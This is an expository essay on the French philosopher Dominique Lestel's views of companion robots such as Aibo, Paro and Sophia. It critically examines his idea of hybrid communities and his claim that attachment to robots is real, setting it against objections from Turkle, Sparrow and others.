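# Dominique Lestel on companion robots and human attachment to machines

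## Who Lestel is and how he came from animals to robots

Dominique Lestel is a French philosopher who teaches contemporary philosophy and philosophical ethology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Ethology is the science of animal behaviour. In his philosophical version of it, Lestel studies how humans become what they are by sharing their lives with animals, plants, fungi, "quasi-autonomous artifacts" and ghosts, according to Creative Disturbance's profile *Dominique Lestel*. These artifacts include robots, and Lestel has written at length about them, especially social robots, which engineers build to interact with people, animals or other robots as social partners. He holds that people's attachment to these machines is real, and he has also warned against it.

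Lestel studied minds and animals before he worked in a robotics laboratory. According to the biography published with *Steps to an Ethology of Insurrectionary Machines* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave in Paris, he introduced cognitive science to the ENS in the 1990s. He also directed a cognitive ethology team at France's national museum of natural history for many years. In 2013–14 he held a post from the CNRS, the French national research agency, in the computer science department of the University of Tokyo. He returned to Japan in 2017–18 as a visiting professor in a robotics laboratory at Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology. He then spent 2018–19 at Stanford, where, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Dominique Lestel*, he was writing about "existential machines" and the emotional side of dealing with them. In early 2025 he was again at the University of Tokyo.

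Lestel's move from animals to machines was less of a shift than these dates suggest, because he was already interested in machines before his book *L'Animalité* came out. In a footnote to *How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living* (2017), he recalls a conference on artificial life in Brussels in 1993, three years before the book. He told the audience that their field belonged where the history of automata meets the history of puppets, and the engineers rejected the idea. He later tried to fit robots into a concept he had worked out for people and animals.

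### The hybrid community

That concept is the hybrid community, in which humans and non-humans live together and share meaning, interests and affects. Lestel set it out in *L'Animalité* ("Animality", 1996). The first half of the book surveys how Western thinkers have pictured animals, from Descartes's animal-machines to feral children and the animals that ethologists study. The second half, much of which appeared in English as Lestel (2014), treats animality as something that develops between humans and animals to the extent that they share meaning and interests, however strange they remain to each other. A shepherd, a dog and a flock would be a simple example. Each reads the others' movements and has something at stake in where the flock goes, and any description of the dog's working life would have to include the shepherd and the sheep. According to CRC Press's summary of *The Philosophical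 Ethology of Dominique Lestel*, the idea became the centre of his work on animals.

Lestel summarized its main premise in an interview on 9 August 2012, which Estebanez (2013) published as *Penser les communautés hybrides* ("Thinking hybrid communities"). He asks how far humans and animals spill over into each other, rather than the usual question of what separates them, and answers that people become human through their relations with beings who are not. When Jean Estebanez, the interviewer, suggests that this is a question about ties, Lestel rejects the word because it implies that the parties already exist and then link up to form a society. He thinks the shared life comes first and the partners take shape within it.

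He also separates a relation from a shared existence. A relation, as he first uses the word, is an occasional thing in which two entities meet at some point and for some while. In a shared existence a living being has spaces and times in common with many other entities of very different kinds, and Lestel calls this a "co-extension". Estebanez presses him: people in a relation are also together and then apart, only over shorter stretches, so is the difference really so radical? Lestel gives ground and agrees that it is not. What he keeps is the order of events. Someone who says "relation" imagines two beings who exist beforehand, whereas in a common life the relation comes first and the beings develop out of it. (By this point he has used "relation" for both sides of his own contrast, which does not help.)

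After this concession, Lestel still claims that the dog and its owner would each have been someone else without the life they shared. He supports the idea of blurred boundaries with an example from biology. The ecophysiologist Scott Turner describes small marine worms that build channels in the beach that filter water for their bodies. A physiologist would call a device that does this a kidney, so it is hard to say where the worm ends and its surroundings begin. The example shows that an organism's boundary can be unclear, but it gives much less support to the claim that partners in a household make each other who they are. Lestel himself says that how anyone enters into a relation in the first place needs more exploring.

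This gap is awkward in the case of robots. A puppy and a family can start shaping each other in the first week, but engineers who have never met the family have settled much of a robot's behaviour before it leaves the factory.

Lestel nonetheless writes in the 2017 article that social robots are meant to bring about communities of this kind, and he refers the reader back to *L'Animalité* for the idea. The members of a community with robots must negotiate whether the robot is alive, a question nobody in the shepherd's community has to settle about the dog. Engineers alter the machine, and people alter themselves, until the two existences are, as Lestel puts it, "mutually compatible".

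In the 2012 interview, Lestel already draws the distinction that makes this possible, between asking what another being is and asking what it can do and what one can do to it. The second question can be asked even about ghosts. Whatever they are, people act because of them, and shamans and sorcerers claim to act on them in return. A robot can likewise be studied this way without first settling what it is, though the argument leaves open what kind of partner it would be.

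### From animal-machines to animal-like machines

Lestel also traces a historical route from animals to robots, through a doctrine he detests. In *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future* (2011) he goes back to Descartes's view of the animal as a machine and to Nicolas Malebranche, the priest and philosopher who concluded from it that people may do what they like with animals. Lestel then argues that cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that Norbert Wiener developed during the Second World War, borrowed this view, and that engineers used it to start building machines that behave like animals. Grey Walter's robot turtles were an early and clumsy result.

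According to Lestel, this "engineering of the creature", a phrase he takes from Thierry Bardini, was meant to give people back the interlocutors that their own science had taken away, and to replace living beings with manageable artifacts. His history is brisk and partisan, and he quotes neither Wiener nor Walter to support the motives he finds in their work. But it explains why a philosopher of animals would take an interest in electronic toys, and why his first response to them was alarm.

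Three of these toys and robots recur in his texts:

- Tamagotchi is a pocket-sized digital pet, a craze of the late 1990s, whose owner has to keep feeding and tending it.
- Aibo is a robot dog by Sony and, in Lestel's 2017 description, the most popular companion robot, meaning a social robot that people live with.
- Paro is a companion robot in the form of a small seal, very popular in Japan.

Lestel treats Tamagotchi as the precursor of what the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle calls relational artifacts, devices that present themselves as having moods or states which their user must understand. In his essay *The Animality to Come*, he calls the wider family "transpecies animals", which includes digital and genetically altered creatures as well as robots. He writes there that the robots have real autonomy, but warns readers not to overestimate it. He also writes that a shared history shapes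 such creatures, whereas an ordinary device is configured through preset options. This applies the premise of the hybrid community to a partnership with a machine. The idea fits a robot that adapts to its owner far better than it fits a Tamagotchi, which follows much the same routine for every owner.

### Machines to live with

Lestel calls a machine existential if its point is that people live with it. He contrasts it with a functional machine, which does something. His usual example of a functional machine is a toaster, which will always be a toaster, whatever anyone dreams of doing with it. In the 2017 article he had not yet settled on the term "existential machine" and wrote of "meaningful artifacts", which he said give meaning and presence to a place or a situation but can also carry out procedures. A nursing home that buys a Paro, for example, presumably wants the robot seal to calm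 somebody down, but the seal can still be existential if it also has a place in someone's life.

The later term, "insurrectionary machine", comes from *Machines insurrectionnelles*, the 2021 book by Lestel and the illustrator Killoffer, whose comic strip runs through it. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, Lestel defines such machines as those that "occupy their position through their frictions with humans". This definition does not require robots to revolt, although the word "insurrectionary" suggests it. Fayard, the publisher, describes machines that disconcert people and with which people must constantly negotiate. Lestel had already used friction in a technical sense in the 2017 article, where he wrote that a subject forms through its frictions with others who take it for an interlocutor. On this reading, a robot gains its position because people have to reckon with it. Fayard also describes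 the book as a plea for people to stop thinking of autonomous robots as mere instruments and consider them as they live with them from day to day.

If the point of these machines is their presence, they belong in a different category from other appliances. Lestel puts AI and "autonomous" robots in one broad class with idols, dolls and puppets. He says that such objects have existed since at least the Palaeolithic and in all cultures, and that philosophers and historians of technology have largely neglected them. The 2017 article adds fetishes, charms and amulets to the class and contains most of the argument for the grouping, which relies mainly on puppets.

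Lestel thinks that a robot, like a puppet, comes to life only in a performance. He complains that Cynthia Breazeal's book about the expressive robot Kismet relies only on engineering and psychology and ignores Kismet's performance. He also gives the audience a role, citing Matthew Cohen, who writes that performers and spectators "conspire" to give a marionette the illusion of life, and George Bernard Shaw, who thought that a marionette's unchanging face excites the imagination more than an actor's can. Puppets also create something like friction. The historian Sally Jane Norman reports that puppeteers struggle with figures that are hard to control, and that the figures' awkward tics can become their most expressive traits. Lestel takes all this as evidence against a sharp division between things and living beings. He mentions that in Wayang, the Indonesian puppet theatre, paper charms cover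 the characters' faces to keep malevolent spirits from animating them, which would make little sense if people were sure the figures were only wood or leather.

The puppet comparison explains well how an object with no inner life can hold an audience's attention, but it is weaker at explaining who controls the object. Lestel concedes that everyone classes the puppet as a wholly manipulated object, and that robots "claim life somewhat more aggressively". A theatre audience knows there is a puppeteer and has agreed to the illusion for an evening, whereas an Aibo's owner lives with the performance for years and doesn't see the people who programmed it. Lestel also claims that only Western culture draws a strict line between the living and the inert, but a few puppet traditions are far from enough to establish this.

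Lestel opened the Paris talk with Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics created in 2015. He calls it the first artifact to obtain citizenship, which Saudi Arabia granted, and asks what purpose such machines serve when they serve no purpose. The question is not a paradox if "no purpose" means "no task", since Sophia doesn't clean or carry anything but still has effects. According to a summary by AIPHI, the seminar series that hosted the talk, Lestel said that humanoid robots persuade people that they need robots and make people ask where the living ends. The robots also produce speech that comes from nobody in particular, which casts some doubt on everyone else's speech, and they signal the arrival of what he calls "existential capitalism", a market in artificial companions.

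Sophia arguably has an ordinary purpose, which is to publicise the company that built it and the state that gave it citizenship. This is compatible with Lestel's definition, because an idol may also bring in money for its temple. A bigger problem is that hardly anybody lives with Sophia. It appears on stages and screens, so it is an excellent example for the comparison with puppets but a poor one for a theory of shared existence. Aibo and Paro fit that theory much better.

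### The texts and their dates

Lestel's views on robots are spread over short pieces whose publication dates may not show when he wrote them. *The Animality to Come* is undated, but the journal *Ctrl-Z* lists it under 2016. In its first note, Lestel thanks the CNRS for the 2013–14 stay in Tokyo that let him work on these questions, and the most recent work he cites dates from 2012. He wrote the 2017 article during a sabbatical year in Tokyo, also with CNRS money, and thanks the same two colleagues in it. Both texts therefore seem to come from the same stay.

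| Written or spoken | Published | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | late 2011 | Lestel, essay on emerging hybrids and the loss of animal species |
| 9 August 2012 | January 2013 | Estebanez, interview on hybrid communities |
| probably 2013–14 | 2016 | Lestel, *The Animality to Come*, on transpecies animals |
| Tokyo sabbatical, probably 2013–14 | 2017 | Lestel, article on existential robotics |
| after visits to robotics laboratories | 31 March 2021 | Lestel and Killoffer, *Machines insurrectionnelles* |
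| 23 October 2025 | October 2025 | Lestel, abstract of the Paris talk |

In 2011 Lestel described an "insidious spell" that leads people to prefer artifacts to animals, and in the 2017 article he urges readers to let machines live. The two texts were published six years apart but probably written two or three years apart, which matters when judging whether he changed his mind.

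## Why Lestel says attachment to a machine is real

In the 2017 article, Lestel answers people who call attachment to a robot an illusion by describing a child who is distraught because someone wants to replace the child's Aibo with an identical one. He gives no source for this example there, but in *The Animality to Come* he mentions children in Sherry Turkle's research who did not consider their Aibo interchangeable with any other.

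The child's refusal could support three claims: the child's feeling is real, the child and the robot have a real relationship, and the robot is living. Lestel makes all three and moves quickly from one to the next, though they need very different amounts of support. His second and third claims rely on two older texts, one by the American philosopher William James and one by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

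### James's artificial woman

Lestel reads a short note that James published in 1908 as a list of reasons why a man could never fall in love with an artificial woman. She is exactly like a real woman, but she cannot care about him. More precisely, Lestel says, James's objection is that she gives the man no opportunity to believe that she cares. On this reading, being in love depends on how I imagine the other person sees me. Lestel calls this a second-person perspective and builds the rest of his argument on it.

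William James described the "automatic sweetheart" in a footnote in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909) to correct his own argument about God. He had suggested in a lecture that "God" and "matter" might count as synonyms if they implied no different future consequences. He saw the flaw when he imagined a soulless body that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses us so well that nobody could tell her from a woman with a soul. James says that certainly no one would regard her as a full equivalent, because people crave "inward sympathy and recognition, love and admiration" and value outward treatment mainly as a sign of a consciousness they believe in. He argues that a godless universe would disappoint them in the same way.

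Lestel is right that belief is important in the footnote, but James did not think that belief was enough. In the main text of the same chapter, he insists that a belief, however satisfying, is false if there is no reality for it to be true about. The footnote is part of a discussion of whether a pragmatist can believe in another man's headache, and James's answer assumes that the headache really exists. Even if the child believes that Aibo is fond of its owner, James would still want to know whether the robot really is fond of them.

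Lestel's earlier reading was closer to this. In *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future* (2011), he took James to mean that a man could love only a woman who really admired him, and added that robots were not yet capable of real admiration. In the 2017 article, the man needs only an opportunity to believe that she cares, which a robot can provide. Lestel doesn't comment on the change, although much of his later argument depends on it.

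### Turing's test as admission to a club

Lestel admits that belief is hard to define, and he values Turing's test because it replaces belief with a procedure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

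Lestel compares the Turing test to the way a club admits members. Someone who already belongs to the club of intelligent agents recognises a newcomer, who may legitimately use trickery to get in. On this reading, the test does not define intelligence. Turing gives the reading some support, since he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. When the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson complained that a machine could only signal feelings and never have them, Turing replied that nobody can check whether other people have them either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

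Turing's test does not give Lestel the case he needs, in which someone knowingly admits the newcomer. Turing's interrogator doesn't know which of the two is the machine and lets it in by mistake, and the test counts her errors. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The child with the Aibo has made no such mistake, so Aibo does not enter the child's life by passing for a dog. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, remarks that Aibo's moulded plastic and mechanical gait leave little room for the illusion that it is alive.

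### From "what is living?" to "you"

Lestel acknowledges that neither James nor Turing discusses what life is, but he takes from them the more general lesson that whoever identifies something as loving, intelligent or alive takes part in the identification. He therefore replaces the question "What is a living being?" with "What is a living being for me?", and suggests that the answer is whoever can share my existence. Biologists become "only consultants in the matter of the living". Aibo can count as living for the child even if no biologist would accept it, and an organism that every biologist accepts may not count in the life of someone it does not convince.

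Lestel also defines living beings as all those that at least one other living being recognises as living. This definition has no starting point, because a child's recognition can make Aibo count as living only if the child is already living, which requires somebody else to have recognised the child, and so on. Lestel could stop the regress by starting with organisms, but then biologists would decide which beings count as living at the start. The definition is also very broad, since recognition by one child is enough for Aibo to qualify. In a footnote Lestel says that all prey is living on this view. He considers the objection that people sometimes eat earth, and replies that at least some earth must then be living.

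On the more demanding second-person view, something is living for me if I can meet it as a "you", with a will, a desire or at least a point of view that encounters mine. The effect is greater if that point of view focuses on me. Lestel finds the idea in Martin Buber, who thought the individual emerges in the relation between "I" and "Thou", and in George Herbert Mead, who thought the self knows itself only through a "you". He complains that they limited it to talk between humans, or between humans and God. If it covers any encounter between points of view, machines can qualify. He cites the Swiss artist Christian Denisart, who thinks people would become attached to a coffee machine if someone gave it two wheels and a pair of eyes.

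Denisart's coffee machine shows that people can attribute a point of view to something that has none, and Lestel's definition refers only to what they can attribute. Yet he also thinks that friction with others who recognise it in turn forms a subject, so the Aibo would have to regard the child as something. The doctoral thesis *"Social" robots?* argues that a social robot confronts people as a "you" and calls their responsibility into question, but that this does not make the robot a subject. The Aibo case supports that position better than Lestel's.

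Lestel thinks people must want living machines before they can have any, but that they also need suitable technology and a setting in which to meet the machine. He calls the result an "existential contract". These requirements rule out, or at least make it harder to defend, the idea that a child could bring a brick to life by being fond of it.

### Real feelings from simulated ones

Lestel next introduces what he calls the non-transitivity of the simulation of affects. In logic, a relation is transitive if it carries along a chain. For example, if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Anna is taller than Carl. Lestel argues that being simulated does not carry along a chain of causes. Aibo's affection is simulated, but the child's affection in response to it is not. The distress at the proposed swap affects the child just as any other distress would.

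Lestel is right that a simulated feeling can cause a real one, and his main opponent agrees. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, had already written that a machine may have only simulated emotion but "the feelings it evokes are real". This point establishes that the person's feeling is real, but it doesn't favour either side on anything else. It is also hard to reconcile with Lestel's claim, in the same paragraph, that within a relational perspective there is no difference between affection and the simulation of affection. Non-transitivity depends on that difference, because without it a simulated feeling causing a real one would not be notable.

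Both writers also give an adult example. Turkle recounts that Cynthia Breazeal led the design of Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT, and was its chief programmer, tutor and companion. When Breazeal finished her doctorate, Kismet had to stay in the laboratory that had paid for it. She described a sharp sense of loss, and building a new Kismet would not have been the same. A ten-year-old who overheard graduate students discussing the arrangement objected that Cynthia was Kismet's mother. Lestel retells the story in the 2011 essay, following Turkle closely, and attributes Breazeal's sense of loss to her experience as a caretaker. He says that looking after a dependent machine creates strong attachments by itself, regardless of the machine's intelligence.

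Breazeal's case is better evidence than the child's in one respect. She had programmed the robot, so ignorance of how it worked cannot explain what she felt. But Kismet was also the product of years of her own work, and a sculptor might feel much the same on leaving a statue behind. The caretaking explanation plausibly accounts for Breazeal's attachment, but it gives no reason to think that Kismet took part in the relationship.

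### What a refused replacement shows

People refuse identical replacements for many things that aren't alive. A widow, for example, would probably not want a perfect copy of her wedding ring. Sparrow acknowledges in a footnote that a cheap watch or even a rock can acquire sentimental value through the people and events we associate with it, and that some grief at losing it is understandable. He adds that a family might come to feel this way about a robot pet if the children had grown up with it. The grief would then be for the loss of something that prompts memories, not for the robot itself.

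A child's refusal to swap an Aibo shows only that the child is attached to that particular one. Lestel calls it premature to put the robot on a level with a companion dog, and says only that it belongs neither with simple machines nor, presumably, with dogs. Even this goes a little too far, because people also refuse to swap a ring, which is a simple object.

The child also has a practical reason to refuse a replacement. According to Sony's publicity, which Sparrow quotes at length, an Aibo's behaviour depends on how its owner has treated it, and no two are alike. A new Aibo would match the old one only in its hardware. It would help to know whether the child would accept a new body if Sony moved the old Aibo's memory into it. If so, the child would be attached to something like a character; if not, the child would be treating the robot more as people treat a keepsake.

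Turkle reports a study in which 30 children of elementary-school age took home Furbies, small talking robots that appear to learn English from their owners. When the Furbies began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Their reasons are more telling than the refusal. They had felt like successful parents and were not going to hand in a sick baby. The widow might want her ring repaired, but not for the ring's sake, whereas these children seem to have been concerned for the Furby. That fits Lestel's second-person view quite well, though it is only evidence about how children see the toy. Turkle's article gives no exact count of the refusals, and no comparison with children whose favourite teddy bear had fallen apart.

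### Self-deception

Sparrow objects mainly to robot pets for lonely old people, but his objection applies to the child as well. He assumes that robots feel nothing, so they cannot share an experience or return affection. He argues that love and grief have value because of the relationships they come from, and that a robot is the wrong object for them. What looks like grief for a robot pet may be "a morally deplorable sentimentality". To love a robot as one loves a dog, the owner would have to believe that it loves back. Sparrow accepts that owners consciously know they have bought a robot, so he says the false belief is subconscious. He argues that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls this duty weak, but thinks it is strong enough to rule out spending time and energy on a worthless relationship. He also thinks manufacturers do wrong if they intend or foresee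 the delusion. He says his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

Lestel replies that moralising the question avoids answering it. He asks how anyone can act justly if people can no longer tell an animal from a machine, and he calls the moral option a "non-option". But Sparrow thinks that owners can tell the difference. He objects to what they feel despite knowing that the robot is a machine, and uncertainty about categories does not weaken his premise that the robot returns none of their affection.

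Sparrow's argument is weaker on the subconscious belief, because his only evidence for it is the feelings it is supposed to explain. Turkle describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of its arms was broken, and the children tried to comfort it. Brian Scassellati, Cog's principal developer, then spent about half an hour showing each child how the robot tracked eyes and imitated movements, down to the long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Sparrow could say that the false belief survived the explanation, but it seems at least as likely that the children's affection never depended on a belief about how Cog worked.

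In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) rejects the charge of sentimentality by drawing on the older puzzle of why people have feelings about fictional characters. A reader who cries over a death in a novel need not believe, at any level, that somebody has died. If affection for robots works like this, the child can love Aibo without self-deception. This is a better defence than Lestel's own, but he might not welcome it, since it likens Aibo to characters who don't exist.

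### One-sided care

Turkle's objection applies even if no one is deceived. She grants that people's feelings for robots are real, but says that a relationship also depends on what the robot feels. With a robot, people act out both halves of the relationship. When another person lets us down, what we hoped for was at least possible.

Turkle's strongest example is Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. Some of the staff at his rehabilitation centre had hurt him, and one had dragged him by his tubes. Richard told Turkle that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the sadistic staff member because that person "had a story" and he could find out about it. His preference shows what Turkle means by authenticity, which has little to do with how convincing or pleasant a companion is. It doesn't settle what others should want, and a patient in worse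 danger might well choose the robot.

Lestel answers that Turkle "remains obsessed with essentialist fears of another era" and that the children she studied were less dogmatic than she is. An essentialist, in his sense, thinks each thing has a single fixed nature. But Turkle's question doesn't depend on essentialism, because someone can agree that Aibo's status is open and still ask whether anything in it is worse off when the child leaves.

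If instead the child were replaced by an equally attentive one, Aibo's behaviour might change as the new owner treated it differently, but Aibo would not be distraught, since by Lestel's own account its affects are simulated. Yet in the 2017 article Lestel writes as though the care ran both ways: a Paro "lavishes" affection on us, we recognise the robot through its recognition of us, and we and the robot come to depend on each other. If the affects are simulated, he can't use these words in their usual sense. This is the most serious flaw in his argument, and it is awkward because he began with James's sweetheart, whose only defect was that she did not care.

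The child and Aibo have a relationship in the ordinary sense that they share a history, with habits and routines that change the child and, to some degree, the robot. Many human relationships are also lopsided, such as a parent's with a newborn, though a baby, unlike Aibo, suffers when neglected. Lestel is right about Aibo if "a real relationship" means a shared history, but he has not shown that the child and the robot care about each other. His hybrid communities, with their shared interests and affects, seem to need something closer to mutual care.

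### Nozick's machine and self-hypnosis

Lestel also challenges the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people a pleasant simulated life. In Lestel's summary, Nozick holds that we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and to live in contact with reality. Sparrow uses a similar case to argue against robot pets. He imagines connecting our aged grandparents to a virtual world of parties, ballroom dances and skiing trips while they lie in a drab nursing home. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing.

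Lestel replies that Nozick takes for granted what counts as real, when this is "negotiable". He asks who would accept a film in which sadists mutilate digital dogs. No dog suffers, but viewers are right to find the film disgusting. This is a good example of a reaction that is fitting even without a victim. But their disgust doesn't make the pixels capable of pain, and Aibo's owners can't decide by agreement whether it feels anything.

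Lestel could have replied more simply that the grandparents in Sparrow's example are cut off from nearly everything around them, whereas the child plays with a real object in a real room, often with other people there. At worst, the child is wrong only about what goes on inside Aibo.

He comes close to this when he answers the charge of self-hypnosis, the suggestion that owners talk themselves into seeing life where there is none. That charge has little force, Lestel writes, because the situation is not one of pure perception. It consists of lives that people share in practice, in a concrete and changing world. This works against the idea that the child is merely seeing things. But a practice can be real while the belief behind it is false. A family might lay a place at the table every evening for a dead grandfather, and the habit could shape the household for years without the grandfather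 ever eating anything. (Lestel, who includes ghosts among the beings with whom humans share their lives, might not mind the comparison.)

Lestel goes further and concludes that a robot ultimately becomes living because we behave with it as if it were. But treating a thing as something makes it so only in some cases. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and Aibo can become a pet or a member of the family in a similar way, but a poisonous mushroom does not become nourishing because a cook treats it as food.

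Lestel can reply that "living", as he uses the word, describes the same kind of status as a banknote's. He says he arrives at a form of living agent that falls outside biology, and he attributes to the robot "if not life, then at least a life", with a status not quite a dog's but very different from a toaster's. His conclusion is defensible on this reading, but mainly because he has changed what "living" means. The word no longer implies that Aibo can be hungry, frightened or lonely, which is a large part of what people want to know when they ask whether something is alive.

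## How he compares robots with pets and domestic animals

In the 2017 article, Lestel gives companion robots a status "not quite the same as a dog's" but far from a toaster's, because they arouse real feelings in their owners. The comparison is therefore based on how a thing affects the person who lives with it, and gives little information about what goes on inside it. Lestel adds that engineers may call their robots mere machines, no better than toasters, even when their own experience of working with them suggests otherwise.

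Lestel's phrase "not quite" a dog suggests that the robot differs from a dog only in degree, and not by much. His wording in *The Animality to Come* is more careful, grouping robots with neither simple machines nor dogs. That position is easier to defend, and research with children gives it some support. According to The Psychologist, Gail Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15, who each played with an Aibo and an Australian Shepherd for 45 minutes apiece. The researchers asked whether the robot and the dog ate, could feel happy and liked the child, and whether it was all right to hit them. The children clearly distinguished the real dog from the robot, but the overall results were mixed, and Aibo may belong to a new category that is neither artifact nor living being.

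### "Communal but not domestic"

Lestel also calls robot animals "communal but not domestic". They are communal because they live with people every day and change those people's lives, as members of a hybrid community do. He doesn't explain "not domestic", but he probably means that robots, unlike dogs, have no wild ancestors that people tamed and bred.

But Lestel rejects the idea of domestication later in the same essay, calling it "probably one of the most phantasmic notions of modern times". He argues that people have always confused the animal with the animal who lives with us. They assume that the second is the first after some transformation, which they call "domestication". Lestel thinks the two are very different creatures that resemble each other only superficially, even though they share one biological organism. On this view, a pet cat would be a different being from the cat in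 a zoology textbook.

If he is right, the family dog is also communal but not domestic, so that description no longer distinguishes robots from pets. He weakens the distinction further by writing that the opposition between wild and domestic has "lost all relevance".

There is also good evidence that domestication changed dogs. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, point out that dogs have skills for communicating with people that researchers have not observed in wolves reared by humans. Since those wolves also live with people, a shared household can't explain the whole difference. Much of it must come from the more than 10,000 years that dogs and humans have evolved together. Lestel's distinction helps describe an individual pet's life, but it leaves out ancestry, which Aibo does lack.

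### Transpecies animals

Lestel divides his transpecies animals into three groups. Some are purely digital. The anthropologist Katie King, for example, trained a dog called Saudade to herd sheep in the virtual world Second Life. Others are robots, such as Aibo, Paro and the Zhu Zhu Pets, robot hamsters that were a craze in 2009–10. The rest are organisms that people have altered. The artist Eduardo Kac, for example, commissioned Alba, a rabbit that has a jellyfish gene and glows green under the right light.

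Lestel applies his usual test to robots, pets and domestic animals: whether people can share a life with them. He calls the result an "a posteriori animality" because it emerges only through what humans and creatures experience together. He finds it unproductive to insist that transpecies animals are animals like any others, or that they are only machines, and would rather ask how they change what people mean by an animal.

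King describes her own case more cautiously. She thinks Saudade exists and evolves but is not living, because it cannot reproduce, and that she and the dog together "model some kinds of mammalian attachment". Alba is harder to fit into the category. Lestel himself says that creatures like Alba need food, can feel pain and pleasure, and have a well-being that people must worry about. None of this is true of Saudade or Aibo. Grouping them together may help to explain how ideas about animals are changing, but it obscures these differences, which matter most for the rabbit's welfare.

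### Malebranche and the charge of error

In the 2011 essay, Lestel treats Nicolas Malebranche as more than a follower of Descartes. Descartes had been rather vague about whether animals have feelings, but Malebranche denied that they do, partly on the theological ground that animals have not sinned and so cannot suffer. He then had to explain why people are upset when they see an animal in pain, and according to Lestel, he answered that their senses deceive them. Lestel calls this attitude "epistemic perversion". In a footnote he repeats Maurice Merleau-Ponty's story that Malebranche used to beat his dog while saying that it felt nothing.

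This may help to explain why Lestel later refuses to dismiss feelings for robots as error. That is an inference, since he doesn't make the connection himself, but the two disputes are alike. In both, someone starts from a theory about what a creature is and concludes that anyone who feels otherwise is mistaken. Lestel made a similar complaint about modern scientists in his 2012 interview with Estebanez. He says an ethologist's cat is a real member of the family at home, but in the laboratory the ethologist has to treat it as a bundle of reflexes. The engineers he describes, who call their robots toasters despite their own experience, fit the same pattern.

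The parallel is too weak to vindicate feelings for robots. Malebranche was wrong because dogs do suffer, as the people he corrected had noticed. By Lestel's own account, Aibo's affects are simulated, so a child who pities it has not noticed any suffering. Malebranche's mistake shows only that feelings are sometimes better evidence than a theory. Lestel did not apply this lesson to robots when he wrote about Malebranche, and in the same essay he calls robot companions "emotional traps". If Malebranche influenced his defence of attachment to robots, the influence appears only in the later texts.

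### Turkle's turtles

Lestel twice uses a story from Sherry Turkle as evidence that people are coming to prefer artificial animals. In 2011, he wrote that adolescents Turkle met at the Orlando zoo found artificial turtles more alive than real ones. He writes in *The Animality to Come* that American preteens who saw real turtles alongside robots that behaved like turtles found the robots "more convincing".

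Turkle's own account, in the London Review of Books (2006), is different. She describes a long queue on Thanksgiving weekend at a museum exhibition about Darwin that included live Galápagos turtles. The museum was in New York, and *Is There a Turtle in This Text?*, an article about the anecdote, adds that the turtle in the glass case was completely still. Turkle's fourteen-year-old daughter said, "They could have used a robot." Turkle then asked other visitors whether they cared that the turtle was alive. A ten-year-old girl said she would prefer a clean robot because the water looked dirty. A twelve-year-old thought live turtles were unnecessary "for what the turtles do", but her father protested that the whole point was that they were real.

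So there was no robot turtle. The children were comparing a real animal with a machine they imagined, and none of the children Turkle quotes said the machine would be more alive. Lestel's Orlando setting may come from another of Turkle's stories, which First Things' *The New Real* repeats beside the museum visit. A Disney executive told her that the first visitors to Animal Kingdom, a park in Orlando with live animals, complained that the animals weren't realistic enough. Lestel seems to have merged this story with the museum visit.

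Lestel warned in 2011 of people who can't tell animals from artifacts and prefer the artifacts. The children in the queue could tell them apart, but Turkle was unsettled that being alive seemed to have no intrinsic value for them in that setting, as she wrote in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006). Her daughter was concerned about the turtle's imprisonment, however, so children who favored the robot could also have wanted the turtle to be let go.

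A motionless turtle behind glass is also a poor test by Lestel's own standards, since the children do not live with it. Asking them whether a robot could replace their cat would have been more informative.

### Dogs meet Aibo

Lestel's other piece of evidence concerns how dogs react to Aibo. He writes that a robot dog is an intermediary creature for a real one, neither another dog nor a remote-controlled car, and cites an experiment by Hungarian ethologists and a researcher from Sony. Kubinyi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004), in *Social behaviour of dogs encountering AIBO, an animal-like robot*, tested 24 adult pet dogs and 16 aged four to five months. Each dog met one of four partners:

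- a remote-controlled car
- an ordinary Aibo
- an Aibo in a furry cover that smelled of puppy
- a two-month-old puppy

In the neutral situation, the dog could interact freely with the partner for one minute in a closed arena, with its owner present. In the feeding situation, the partner arrived while the dog was eating.

Both age groups distinguished to some extent between living and non-living partners. The furry Aibo drew significantly stronger responses than the car. Kubinyi and colleagues do not report the same for the ordinary Aibo in their summary, but *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?*, Discover magazine's report on the experiment, says the dogs preferred even the bare robot to the car. Lestel's "intermediary creature" therefore fits the furry Aibo best. The experiment did not include a car in a furry, puppy-scented cover, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the robot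 and how much from the smell and the fur.

Some dogs took Aibo seriously enough to attack it. Discover describes a Belgian shepherd that growled as Aibo walked towards the dog's plate of meat. A real dog would have paused, but Aibo kept walking, and the shepherd jumped over the plate at it. More often, the dogs would approach, make a play gesture, wait a second and lose interest when Aibo didn't respond.

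This second reaction is closer to Lestel's main interest than the one he cites. His second-person view depends on an encounter between two points of view, and the dogs invited such an encounter but got no response. Children will keep playing with a partner that contributes very little, so their longer engagement with Aibo may reflect their imagination more than the robot's abilities.

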